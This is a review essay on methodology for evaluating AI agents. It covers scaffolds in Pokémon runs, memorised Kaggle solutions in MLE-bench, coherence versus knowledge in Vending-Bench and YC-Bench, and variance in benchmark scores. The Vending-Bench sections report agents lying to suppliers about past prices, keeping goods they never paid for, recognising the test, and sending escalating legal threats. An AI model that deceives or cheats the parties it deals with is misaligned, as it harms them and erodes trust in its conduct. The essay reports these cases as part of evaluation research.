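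They also changed the scaffold. Coding agents such as Claude Code had standard tools for the game, including path-finding, but tended to lose track of their progress over thousands of decisions. Models of the same kind succeeded when they used PokéAgent's own memory and reflection. Without a scaffold, the models completed effectively 0% of the route, despite knowing a great deal about Pokémon.

That last result may already be out of date, because Anthropic has since said that Claude Fable 5 completed a Pokémon game "with vision alone". In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze points out that Anthropic gave no step count, cost or number of attempts, and did not define its "minimal" scaffold. If the claim holds up, newer models need far less help from a scaffold, but the missing details make it hard to tell how much less.

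### Reporting the two separately

The smallest factorial design that can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's tests two models with each of two scaffolds, which gives four scores. When a developer improves a scaffold for a new model, the previous model should also play with the improved scaffold, at least on a shorter part of the game. Otherwise a higher score could come from either the model or the scaffold, as in the Claude runs.

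Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use if they can run only one. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold gives every model the same simple interface and makes it decide what to write down. Bigio and Sanders, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, argue for the settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, because they best match real use. That is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but a shared interface is better for comparing models, even though it favors those that take good notes. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels. Its co-founder François Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

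*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that researchers testing a single part report similar details, including what support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. For a game agent, the scaffold's description should also list what it reads from the game's memory and any maps, routes or tips that a person wrote into it. An entry for Astra might read "GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, Standard scaffold, $26,098, 62.7%", followed by the scaffold's version and the number of runs.

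If the scaffold has parts that can be switched off, the evaluator should publish the score for every combination tested. Readers can calculate Shapley or leave-one-out shares from a complete table of scores, but not the other way around.

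## Do remembered Kaggle solutions raise machine-learning scores?

People can list the tips written into an agent's scaffold, but not all the tips its model picked up in training. Kaggle offers many such tips, because winners typically explain their approach on its forum after a competition closes, and many entrants publish their notebooks, which combine code with commentary. MLE-bench uses 75 past Kaggle competitions, so an agent that appears to be engineering a solution may be recalling a published one.

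*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours per Kaggle competition. A submission wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% when at least 1,000 teams entered, and in the top 40% when fewer than 250 did. The main figure is the share of attempts that win any medal, which was 16.9% for the best agent of 2024.

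### Answers, code, ideas and craft

The crudest form of memorization is recalling the answers themselves. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset about the Titanic, it reproduced several more. MLE-bench's rules therefore require an agent's predictions to come from a model it has trained, not from the agent itself. The rules don't prevent an agent from using a remembered solution to train that model.

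An agent copies code if its program contains passages from a published notebook. It copies an idea if it has read how the competition's winners approached the problem and writes its own program to do the same. General craft is different because it consists of habits that help in many competitions, such as averaging the predictions of several models.

It is hard to tell an agent's skill from its memory of other people's solutions. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes an agent called Malena that entered a 2019 competition on detecting blindness. In separate runs, two different language models inside Malena arrived at pseudo-labeling, in which a trained model labels the unlabeled data and then trains again on the enlarged set. The paper calls this independent rediscovery, but it also describes pseudo-labeling as a technique borrowed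 from the Kaggle community, so both models had probably read about it. The runs don't show whether either model remembered its use in that particular competition.

A program can beat many human teams on Kaggle without remembering past solutions. AutoGluon, which fits and combines standard models for tables of data, contains no language model and so can't recall forum posts. In *AGENTGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) ran it on 16 past competitions, where it beat 57.9% of the human teams on average. AIDE, a scaffold written for Kaggle competitions, beat 57.6% using the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tan and colleagues' own system, AgentGA, beat 71.1% with the same language model. Memory may account for some of AgentGA's extra 13 points, but so may better engineering, and AgentGA also used far more computing than AIDE.

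Tan and colleagues say that their scores reflect "whatever public prior knowledge the underlying models bring" and do not measure the ability to solve each task from scratch. They had no held-out competitions to check against, and they recommend using newer ones. They also acknowledge that using the same language model in two systems doesn't remove the problem, because one system may draw more out of the model's memory than the other.

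### Testing what GPT-4o knew

Chan and colleagues tried to measure how well GPT-4o knew each competition. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and it tends to give higher ones to text it saw in training. They defined familiarity with a document of n tokens as the average probability:

familiarity = (1/n) × [ P(w₁) + P(w₂ | w₁) + … + P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) ]

MLE-bench measured a model's familiarity with a text as the mean probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. For each Kaggle competition, it used GPT-4o's base model to average familiarity over the main page and the five most popular forum posts. It found no correlation between this average and the agent's score, which was rescaled to run from the sample submission's score to a gold medal.

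This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model gives a plainly written post high probabilities even if it has never seen it. Well-known competitions may also be harder, since a large prize attracts both more discussion and stronger entrants. GPT-4o might have known such a competition well and still scored badly, which would hide any benefit from the knowledge.

The other test used surface renaming, as the disguised games did. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand, removing the name, every mention of Kaggle and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o, with AIDE, won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the data are consistent with a true drop of up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original rate.

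The rewriting also did not change the datasets. A model that has read dozens of notebooks about one dataset might recognize it from the column headings despite the rewriting.

Both tests also used an agent, GPT-4o with AIDE, that produced a valid submission in only 55% of its attempts. Remembering the winner's approach is little help to an agent that can't produce a usable file. Chan and colleagues say their findings may not hold for later models. Later models are much better, and in 2026 Malena won medals in 62.5% of 30 MLE-bench competitions with GLM 5.2. Anyone can download GLM 5.2 and read its token probabilities, so the familiarity test would be easy to repeat on it.

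(Chan and colleagues also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service kept blocking its output as recitation. The blocked text may have been winning solutions or just very common code.)

### Looking for copied work

In *MLE-bench*, Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a source-code plagiarism detector, to compare agents' code with the top 50 notebooks from the same competition. They would disqualify and review any submission more than 60% similar to a notebook. They found no plagiarism in the submissions that won medals.

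In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether their agent's final solutions were "Novel" or the "Same" as top forum posts. They collected 25 posts from seven competitions and paired them with the solutions, which made 75 pairs. The model answered "Novel" for every pair.

The prompt explains much of why the judge never answered "Same". It asked whether the solution "just copy and pastes the reference discussion", but a forum post is mostly prose and a solution is a program, so even an agent that followed the post point by point could pass. Testing the judge on a few solutions deliberately copied from the posts would have shown whether it could ever answer "Same". The solutions also came from runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which won medals in 43.9% of attempts, whereas the 63.6% medal rate that Nam and colleagues highlight came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

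MLE-STAR also searches the web for suitable models before it writes any code. Nam and colleagues added the search partly because language models' own suggestions were often out of date. For example, one language model proposed logistic regression, a very simple method, for classifying toxic comments. Prior knowledge can therefore hurt an agent's performance if the methods it remembers best are outdated.

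Brilliantov and colleagues ran the largest comparison of code. They collected 1,350 human solutions to their 30 competitions and compared each with every saved version of Malena's code, 924,750 pairs in all. The ordinary Dolos score divides the shared code by all the code in both files, so a short program lifted whole from a very long notebook would get a low score. They instead used containment:

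containment = shared code / code in the smaller file

A pair of Malena and human solutions was flagged only if both its containment and its longest matching passage were higher than in 95% of pairs of human solutions, and none was. At the 99th percentile, containment was 2.0% for Malena's pairs and 45.3% for the human pairs. Human entrants apparently share far more code with each other than Malena shares with them.

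The test was less thorough than the total of 924,750 pairs makes it look. In a later check, Brilliantov and colleagues counted only 62,207 pairs in which both programs addressed the same competition. Most of the comparisons therefore seem to have been between Malena's code and solutions to other problems, where nobody would expect a copy. Still, the test flagged none of the remaining tens of thousands of pairs, which is good evidence that Malena did not reproduce published code.

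Dolos looks for matching sequences of code, so a low similarity score is hardly any evidence about whether an agent reused remembered ideas. An agent that remembers the winning method (the type of network, the image sizes, the way of averaging) and writes a fresh program shares few such sequences with the winner. One way to measure how much reuse Dolos misses would be to give an agent a winning notebook, tell it to reimplement the approach from scratch, and check whether Dolos flags the result.

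The later check, by Brilliantov and colleagues, comes a little closer to an answer. They used a language model to convert code into lists of numbers that are close together when the code does similar things. By this measure, Malena's typical solution was about as similar to a human solution as human solutions were to each other, and there were fewer extreme matches. An agent that had absorbed the winners' ideas could produce this result, but so could one that had worked out a sensible approach alone.

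They also argue that if the solutions were memorized, a model asked to write a whole solution without running any code should score nearly as well as one that can run and test code. It scored much worse. This rules out an agent that simply recites a finished program, but not one that remembers an idea, because testing would also help that agent turn the idea into code that runs on this machine and this data.

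*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) judges an agent's originality by comparing its approaches with what the Kaggle community tried on the same task. It uses ten MLE-bench competitions, chosen because most had close to 1,000 public notebooks or more. An approach that appears in none of the notebooks probably didn't come from them. A low originality score would not prove recall, because the agent could have reinvented an approach that people had already tried.

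### Competitions too recent to remember

A model cannot remember a competition that opened after its training data ends. *TML-Bench* (2026) therefore uses only tabular-data competitions that opened in late October 2025 or later, tests only models whose stated training cutoff is earlier, and gives the agents no internet access. This keeps both code and ideas copied from those competitions out of the scores, so no one has to detect them, but general machine-learning skill still affects the results.

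Unfortunately, the benchmark's overall scores cannot be compared with results on old competitions. For each competition and time limit, the researchers take each model's median over five runs and rescale it:

normalized score = (model − worst model) / (best model − worst model)

The best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however well the best would have placed in the competition. Ranking the raw results on the Kaggle leaderboards would give a figure that could be compared with MLE-bench's.

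Two studies from 2025 allow a comparison, with opposite results. In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) submitted their agent's predictions to Kaggle itself for 15 old competitions from MLE-bench's easiest group and 11 from 2024 and 2025. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered their agent in eight competitions that were still running.

| Agent | Old competitions | Recent competitions |
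|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | Beat 47.6% of entrants (15 competitions) | Beat 14% of entrants (11 competitions) |
| CoMind | Won medals in 36% (75 competitions) | Beat 92.6% of entrants (8 competitions) |

KompeteAI's result looks like what memory would produce, since neither it nor the rival agents won medals in the recent competitions. But Kulibaba and colleagues chose recent competitions with large prizes and strong participation, while the old ones were tasks that an experienced engineer could solve sensibly within two hours. Entrants in the old competitions also had worse tools. MLE-bench's easiest group includes a 2013 competition on recognizing whale calls, held two years before the release of ResNet, an image-recognition network that Nam and colleagues now consider outdated. An agent with newer tools can beat the 2013 entrants without remembering the competition. Some of the 2024 competitions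 may also have closed before the language model's training cutoff, which would make them a poor control for memory.

One result is mild evidence against memory as an explanation. KompeteAI can look up ideas in Kaggle notebooks and research papers, though not solutions to the competition it is working on. Switching this off lowered scores by 2.5 points on the old competitions and 2.4 on the recent ones. If the language model had already known the winning ideas for the old competitions, looking things up should have helped less there.

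CoMind did far better in live competitions than in old ones. By MLE-bench's thresholds, it would have earned a medal in all eight live competitions, including one where it ranked 4th of 1,966 teams and another where it ranked 90th of 827. No winning write-up existed yet, so CoMind could not have remembered one.

CoMind did have other help in the live competitions, because it reads the notebooks that rival entrants publish while a competition is running. The agent can't remember a solution to a live competition, but the notebooks give it the community's current best ideas, which may have much the same effect on its score. CoMind also read notebooks from before the deadline when it attempted the old competitions, so this help can't explain why it did better live. The live ranks also date from before the competitions closed, when two of the competitions had only 51 and 67 teams and the other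 entrants still had time to improve.

Medal rates on old competitions have problems unrelated to memory. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues built new test sets for MLE-bench from the public training data. When Kulibaba and colleagues ran six agents on the 15 old competitions, the agents won medals in 13% to 27% of them on MLE-bench's test sets and in 7% to 13% on Kaggle's real ones. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the files for three of their 30 competitions revealed the answers. In one, the folder of kidney tissue test images also contained the annotations the agent was supposed to predict.

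A better comparison would run the same agent on old and new competitions and use AutoGluon to measure how much easier the old ones are:

memory effect = (agent on old − agent on new) − (AutoGluon on old − AutoGluon on new)

This subtraction also separates memory of particular dungeons from easy seeds in NetHack, and it assumes in each case that easier tasks help both systems equally. If the share of entrants AutoGluon beat were also 34 points lower on recent competitions than on old ones, the drop in KompeteAI's results would be no evidence of memory. The method works only for tabular data, and the new competitions would have to be replaced regularly, as newly written games do.

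## How can lost coherence be told apart from missing knowledge?

Running a simulated business mostly takes ordinary steps, such as e-mailing a supplier or changing a price, repeated over thousands of messages, whereas a Kaggle competition requires specialized skill. An agent that can do all of these steps in the first week but not in the twentieth probably doesn't lack the knowledge. Vending-Bench relies on this reasoning, which is sound but incomplete, because running even a small business takes some know-how as well as consistency.

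### Easy steps, long runs

In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent looked up popular products, e-mailed wholesalers and had a helper agent stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weekday, the season and the weather. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

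Each model had five runs. One person also did the task for five hours through a chat window, with no preparation beyond the instructions.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67, when the run ended |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
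| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 |

Sonnet's average score was well above the person's, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That is plausible, but the only evidence is their single run and their own opinion.

Most of the derailed runs began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived on the morning of the date given in the confirmation e-mail, although it could come later that day. The helper then reported that there was nothing to stock. Sonnet declared its business closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, then accused the supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini made the same mistake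 about a delivery, then began describing its actions in prose without carrying them out, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Even in its best run, Sonnet lost track of its stock and kept ordering new products while older ones sat in storage.

In these failures, the agents didn't know that goods could arrive after the morning, a fact about the simulator that a sentence in the instructions would have supplied. They also didn't check again, which is a failure of error recovery. The final score reflects both problems, and nobody reran the test with that sentence added.

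### Did the agents fail when their memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson suspected that agents might break down once their context window, the stretch of history they can see, was full. For each of nine models, they compared the average day its sales stopped with the average day its window filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

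That figure depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, although its window did not fill until day 111. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, as one would expect if they failed because old messages had dropped out of view. Sonnet is a partial counterexample, since it kept selling for another 51 days.

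Changing the size of the context window is a better test. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, although a larger window holds more of the run's history. This counts against forgetting as the main cause, at least for one weak model over five runs per setting.

### Vending-Bench 2 as it stands now

Andon Labs made the second version messier. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, and is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

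The standings have changed since September. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology outlet. Its lead is smaller than the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs prints beside Astra's average. This selection combines those figures with the ones in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

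| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

### The know-how that the score rewards

Andon Labs says that Vending-Bench 2 measures the ability to stay coherent and run a business successfully over a year. It reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, without signs of decline, and get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is close to what most people would mean by coherence, but getting good prices is a trade skill that a model could have picked up from reading about retail.

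A successful agent also has to recognize a bad quote, know that large orders earn discounts, judge what customers will pay for a can of soda, and stock enough variety but not too much. Petersson calls the test one of coherence because these decisions have to fit together over time and not just look sensible one by one, according to a summary by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026). That is fair, but an agent that doesn't know typical wholesale prices will make consistently bad purchases.

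Know-how may now matter more than it did in 2025. If the leading models all keep working through the whole year, differences among them can't come from some giving up, and purchase prices are an obvious alternative explanation. For example, according to 新智元's report of a post by Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, but it still came 12th. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result.

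The score rewards a certain ruthlessness too. Opus 5.5 invented a history of low prices to get a discount from a new supplier, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for. (Honesty isn't necessarily expensive, since Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra never lied.)

No published run seems to have varied how much the agent knows about the business. Backlund and Petersson varied the context window, the starting cash and the daily fee, all with GPT-4o mini. Starting with $100 cut sales sharply, but removing the fee didn't raise them, because the agent tended to wait for the next day. Without a comparison between agents with and without, say, a list of fair wholesale prices, "coherence" is the designers' interpretation of the score, not something they have measured.

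### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a simulated startup with $200,000, eight employees and six clients, and scores it by the money left after a year. The agent earns money by finishing contracts on time. Every finished contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it, so costs keep rising. Repeated work for one client builds trust, which can halve the workload of later contracts. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Their offers look attractive, but once the agent accepts one, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only by noticing that their contracts keep failing.

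The agent sees its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, a page of its own notes that the software inserts into the prompt every turn. It can also run a command at any time that lists each client's successes and failures, so an agent with no notes could still spot the dishonest clients if it thought to look. He and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the scratchpad's role when they call it the only way to keep information beyond 20 turns.

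Not knowing the rules explains less here than in Vending-Bench, because the prompt states most of them and warns that some clients are unreliable. He and colleagues also regard their new simulation as immune to contamination, which was reasonable for the models they tested. However, they have since released the code, and general business sense helps in any business simulation.

Twelve models each ran on three seeds. Only five ended with more money on average than they started with, and only three, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, passed $1 million. Failure to detect dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Half of the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than random choice would have.

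| Model | Average final funds | Notes per 100 turns | Checks per accepted contract | Contracts in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 10.6 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

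He and colleagues report that scratchpad use predicted success better than anything else. The three richest models wrote notes often, while eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one per 100 turns. The exception, Sonnet, wrote more notes but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. But better models may both take more notes and choose better contracts. Running Opus without the scratchpad would show how much the notes themselves contributed, but He and colleagues don't report that experiment.

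They did vary how many past turns the agent could see, from 20 to 50, for four models. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20. As in Vending-Bench, showing an agent more of its past did not reliably help. With only three seeds per setting, the exact best settings may not mean much.

Sonnet wrote a correct formula for whether a contract was feasible, along with a rule to do one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four contracts without checking them. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution, much like the knowing-doing gap in NetHack. However, the prompt instructed every agent to run several contracts at once when possible. Sonnet may have been following bad advice over its own judgment, whereas Opus ignored the advice and did well.

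*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a startup for 500 days and is designed to test planning, information gathering and adaptation together, so its score doesn't separate these abilities either.

### Four diagnostic tests

An evaluator who has an agent's failed run, and can copy the state of the simulation, can investigate further in four ways:

| Test | Sign of missing knowledge | Sign of lost coherence |
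|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the run and keep the task the same | Mistakes come at a steady rate | Mistakes become more frequent |
| Ask for the relevant fact when the agent errs | The agent is wrong, and so is a fresh copy of the model | The agent is right, or is wrong where a fresh copy is right |
| Start a fresh agent from the failing state | It makes the same mistake | It recovers |
| Inject a setback | The agent handles it badly at any point in the run | The agent handles it well early and badly late |

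Asking the agent for the fact can remind it of what it forgot, so the evaluator should ask a copy of the agent and let the original continue undisturbed. *LongPuzzleBench* quizzed agents in much this way, but at fixed times rather than at the moment of an error. In YC-Bench, the scratchpad provides some of the same evidence. Grok wrote in its notes that it should avoid one client and that its cash would last only a month, so it had that information. It then took a contract from another client whose contracts had always failed, when it had six days of cash left.

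Andon Labs applies a similar check to decide whether a model has lied to a supplier. It counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Otherwise it assumes an honest mistake, because models "misremember prices all the time". If an agent reads a price in March and gets it wrong in May, it has clearly lost coherence, since a gap in training can't explain the error.

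Researchers can test for lost coherence by giving a fresh agent the failing one's balance, stock and inbox, but not its conversation. In Sonnet's shortest run, a fresh copy would probably have found the delivered goods and stocked the machine. The restart is best done twice, once with the old notes and once without, because if only the agent without notes recovers, the notes were passing on the mistake. None of the teams behind these business simulations reports such a restart, but one run of the original Vending-Bench suggests what it might show. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and complained for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that a delivery e-mail was dated after its attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales, so it evidently knew how to run the machine.

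### The arithmetic of longer runs

The simplest model of a long run assumes that the agent has the same chance ε of a fatal slip at every step:

share of runs still intact after T steps = (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.001, the expected share of runs still intact is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, after 500 steps and 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, after 2,000. Suppose an evaluator instead finds 61% intact after 500 steps but only 2% after 2,000. Then only about one in 30 of the runs intact at step 500 stayed intact for the next 1,500 steps, which implies an average slip rate of about 0.0023 per step, more than twice the early rate.

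A fixed gap in knowledge doesn't explain this rise by itself, because an agent that can't tell a fair price from a bad one is about as likely to overpay in March as in October. Something else must contribute, plausibly cluttered notes or a lost plan.

The work may also have become harder. A vending business has more stock and more suppliers to manage in its tenth month than in its first. In one YC-Bench run, Opus had nine failures with honest clients in the second half of the year, when its better reputation was bringing in more difficult contracts. A missing fact can also matter only late in a run, for example if no supplier goes bankrupt until August.

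The cleanest control is to compare two agents on the same late stretch of tasks. One has worked through the first 1,500 steps, and the other starts there with an accurate written record of the business. If the first makes more errors, its accumulated history is the cause. The second agent should have all the facts, or missing knowledge will add to its errors. A simpler control is to count errors on a single kind of step, such as reordering soda, each month. Shuffling the dates of the setbacks across runs also helps.

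### Do slip rates really rise?

The published evidence is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths and concluded that success falls faster than the constant-rate formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, fits that conclusion. It completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 0.758⁴, or about 33%, of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of them.

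Averaged over all ten models, the score fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the same calculation predicts (0.763⁴, or about 34%). On the longest tasks, the average was 52.1%. Each length used different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of a step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last. This is closer to a measurement of lost coherence, but an early mistake can make later steps wrong even if the agent is no more careless than before. In these runs the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

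In support of the opposite claim, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites a February 2026 post on the philosopher Toby Ord's website, *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given step among runs that have reached it. The paper itself argues that curves of success against task length cannot identify how this rate changes within a task, but repeated runs of the same task can.

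Such curves can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a slip rate of 0.0005 per step and the other half have 0.002, and neither rate ever changes. After 500 steps, about 57% of all runs are intact. If the overall rate were constant, 0.57⁴, or about 11%, would be intact after 2,000 steps. The true figure is about 19%, because nearly all the surviving runs by then are on the easy tasks. The slip rate seems to fall although no agent has become more reliable. Repeating one task many times removes this effect, since every run then has the same difficulty. In a mixed set of tasks, a rising rate is stronger evidence of a real change than a falling one, because the mixture alone makes the rate seem to fall.

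### Measuring the way back

The formula treats every slip as fatal, and real agents sometimes correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model with three rates: q for introducing an error, r for recovering from it, and b for an uncorrected error turning into failure. Long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r. Leaving out b makes the reason easy to see:

long-run share of steps spent on plan = r / (q + r)

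Consider two agents that, while on plan, each have a probability q = 0.001 per step of making a mistake that takes them off it. The agent that recovers at a rate of 0.05 per step spends about 98% of its time on plan, while the one that recovers at a rate of 0.001 spends 50%.

In the same work, GPT-4 running in SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually got an edit right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The drop may not be a failure to recover, because difficult files cause both a first failure and later ones. In repeated runs on the Toolathlon benchmark, an unusual action raised the chance that the next one would also be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for the model and the task.

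Injecting a setback deals with the problem of difficult files. The evaluator makes two copies of one history, adds a setback to one of them, and lets the agent continue from both. Both copies face the same work, so any later difference comes from the setback. In a vending business, the setback could be a missing delivery, and the measure could be the number of days until sales return to the level of the undisturbed copy.

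Vending-Bench 2 includes such setbacks, among them bankrupt suppliers and late deliveries, but its leaderboard gives only the final balance. Staging the same missing delivery on day 10 and again on day 300 would combine this test with the one for run length. If an agent waits a day and checks again the first time but writes to the FBI the second time, missing knowledge doesn't explain the later response.

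## How much of a difference between scores is luck?

An agent that copes with an early setback in a run but not a later one may have lost coherence or just been unlucky. The designs described so far compare average scores, and two averages will usually differ a little even if the evaluator's change had no effect.

Luck comes from the simulated world's random draws and from the model's sampling, and fixing the seed removes only the first. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, a rerun with the same seed reproduces the world but not the score, because the servers that run the model sample unpredictably.

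The model's random sampling affects an agent's score even when the tasks stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on a fixed set of software repairs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and scores still varied when the model was set to choose its likeliest next word.

Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs than averages over many tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), an agent's score on one task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, but its average over the whole benchmark varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. A game of NetHack or a year of vending is one long task, so its score probably varies more like a single-task score than a benchmark average.

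### Four parts of the spread

Suppose several agents play the same NetHack seeds several times each. Statisticians write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + agent + seed + agent-by-seed + remainder

The agent term is how much better or worse than average this agent is across all dungeons, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The seed term is how easy a dungeon is for all agents. The agent-by-seed term is an interaction, meaning how well a particular dungeon suits a particular agent. For example, an early shop may help an agent that trades well. The remainder is the variation in score when the same agent replays the same dungeon, which comes mostly from the model's sampling.

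The variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) splits into the same four parts. Each part takes a different kind of run to measure:

| Part | Runs that measure it |
|---|---|
| Agent | Many agents, each with enough runs for a steady average |
| Seed | Many seeds, all played by the same agents |
| Agent-by-seed | Every agent on every seed, at least twice |
| Remainder | The same agent on the same seed, at least twice |

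*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this method to benchmarks graded by a language model. It points out that if each agent plays each seed only once, the last two parts can't be separated and the noise floor can't be computed.

Estimates of variance are also rough. With k seeds, the estimate of the seed part is typically off by about √(2/(k − 1)) of its value, which is 71% for five seeds and 32% for 20. A reasonable minimum for measuring everything except the agent part is therefore 80 runs, with two agents each playing 20 seeds twice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from, then calculating how many runs the full study needs.

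That calculation is simple for two agents that share n seeds and play each one m times:

variance of the difference = 2 × ( V(agent-by-seed) / n + V(remainder) / (n × m) )

The seed part cancels because both agents played the same dungeons. If they play different seeds, the evaluator has to add 2 × V(seed) / n. More runs on the same seeds shrink only the remainder, while more seeds shrink every part.

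### Thirty points against 26

Suppose agent A averages 30 and agent B averages 26 over five runs each, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 12. If they played different seeds, the standard error of the difference is

12 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 7.6

A lead of 4 points is about half of one standard error, so it says very little. If both agents played the same five seeds and their scores correlate at 0.6, the error shrinks:

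7.6 × √(1 − 0.6) = 4.8

The lead is still smaller than its error. This table shows how many runs would settle the matter if the true difference is 4 points:

| | Different seeds | Same seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with five runs each | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Chance that B comes out ahead anyway | 30% | 20% |
| Runs per agent that make 4 points equal to two standard errors | 72 | 29 |
| Runs per agent for an 80% chance of a significant result | 142 | 57 |

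Even with the third row's 72 runs each, A's measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so careful planners use the last row. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, also concludes that ranking agents takes tens of runs.

The type of run matters as much as the number. A correlation of 0.6 means that the seed part is 60% of the total variance of 144. Suppose that 21.6 of the other 57.6 is agent-by-seed and 36 is remainder. An evaluator who can afford 20 runs per agent could spend them in these ways:

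| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 seed, 20 runs | 6.8 |
| 5 seeds, 4 runs each | 3.5 |
| 20 seeds, 1 run each | 2.4 |

Twenty runs on one seed are worse than five runs on five seeds, which gave 4.8.

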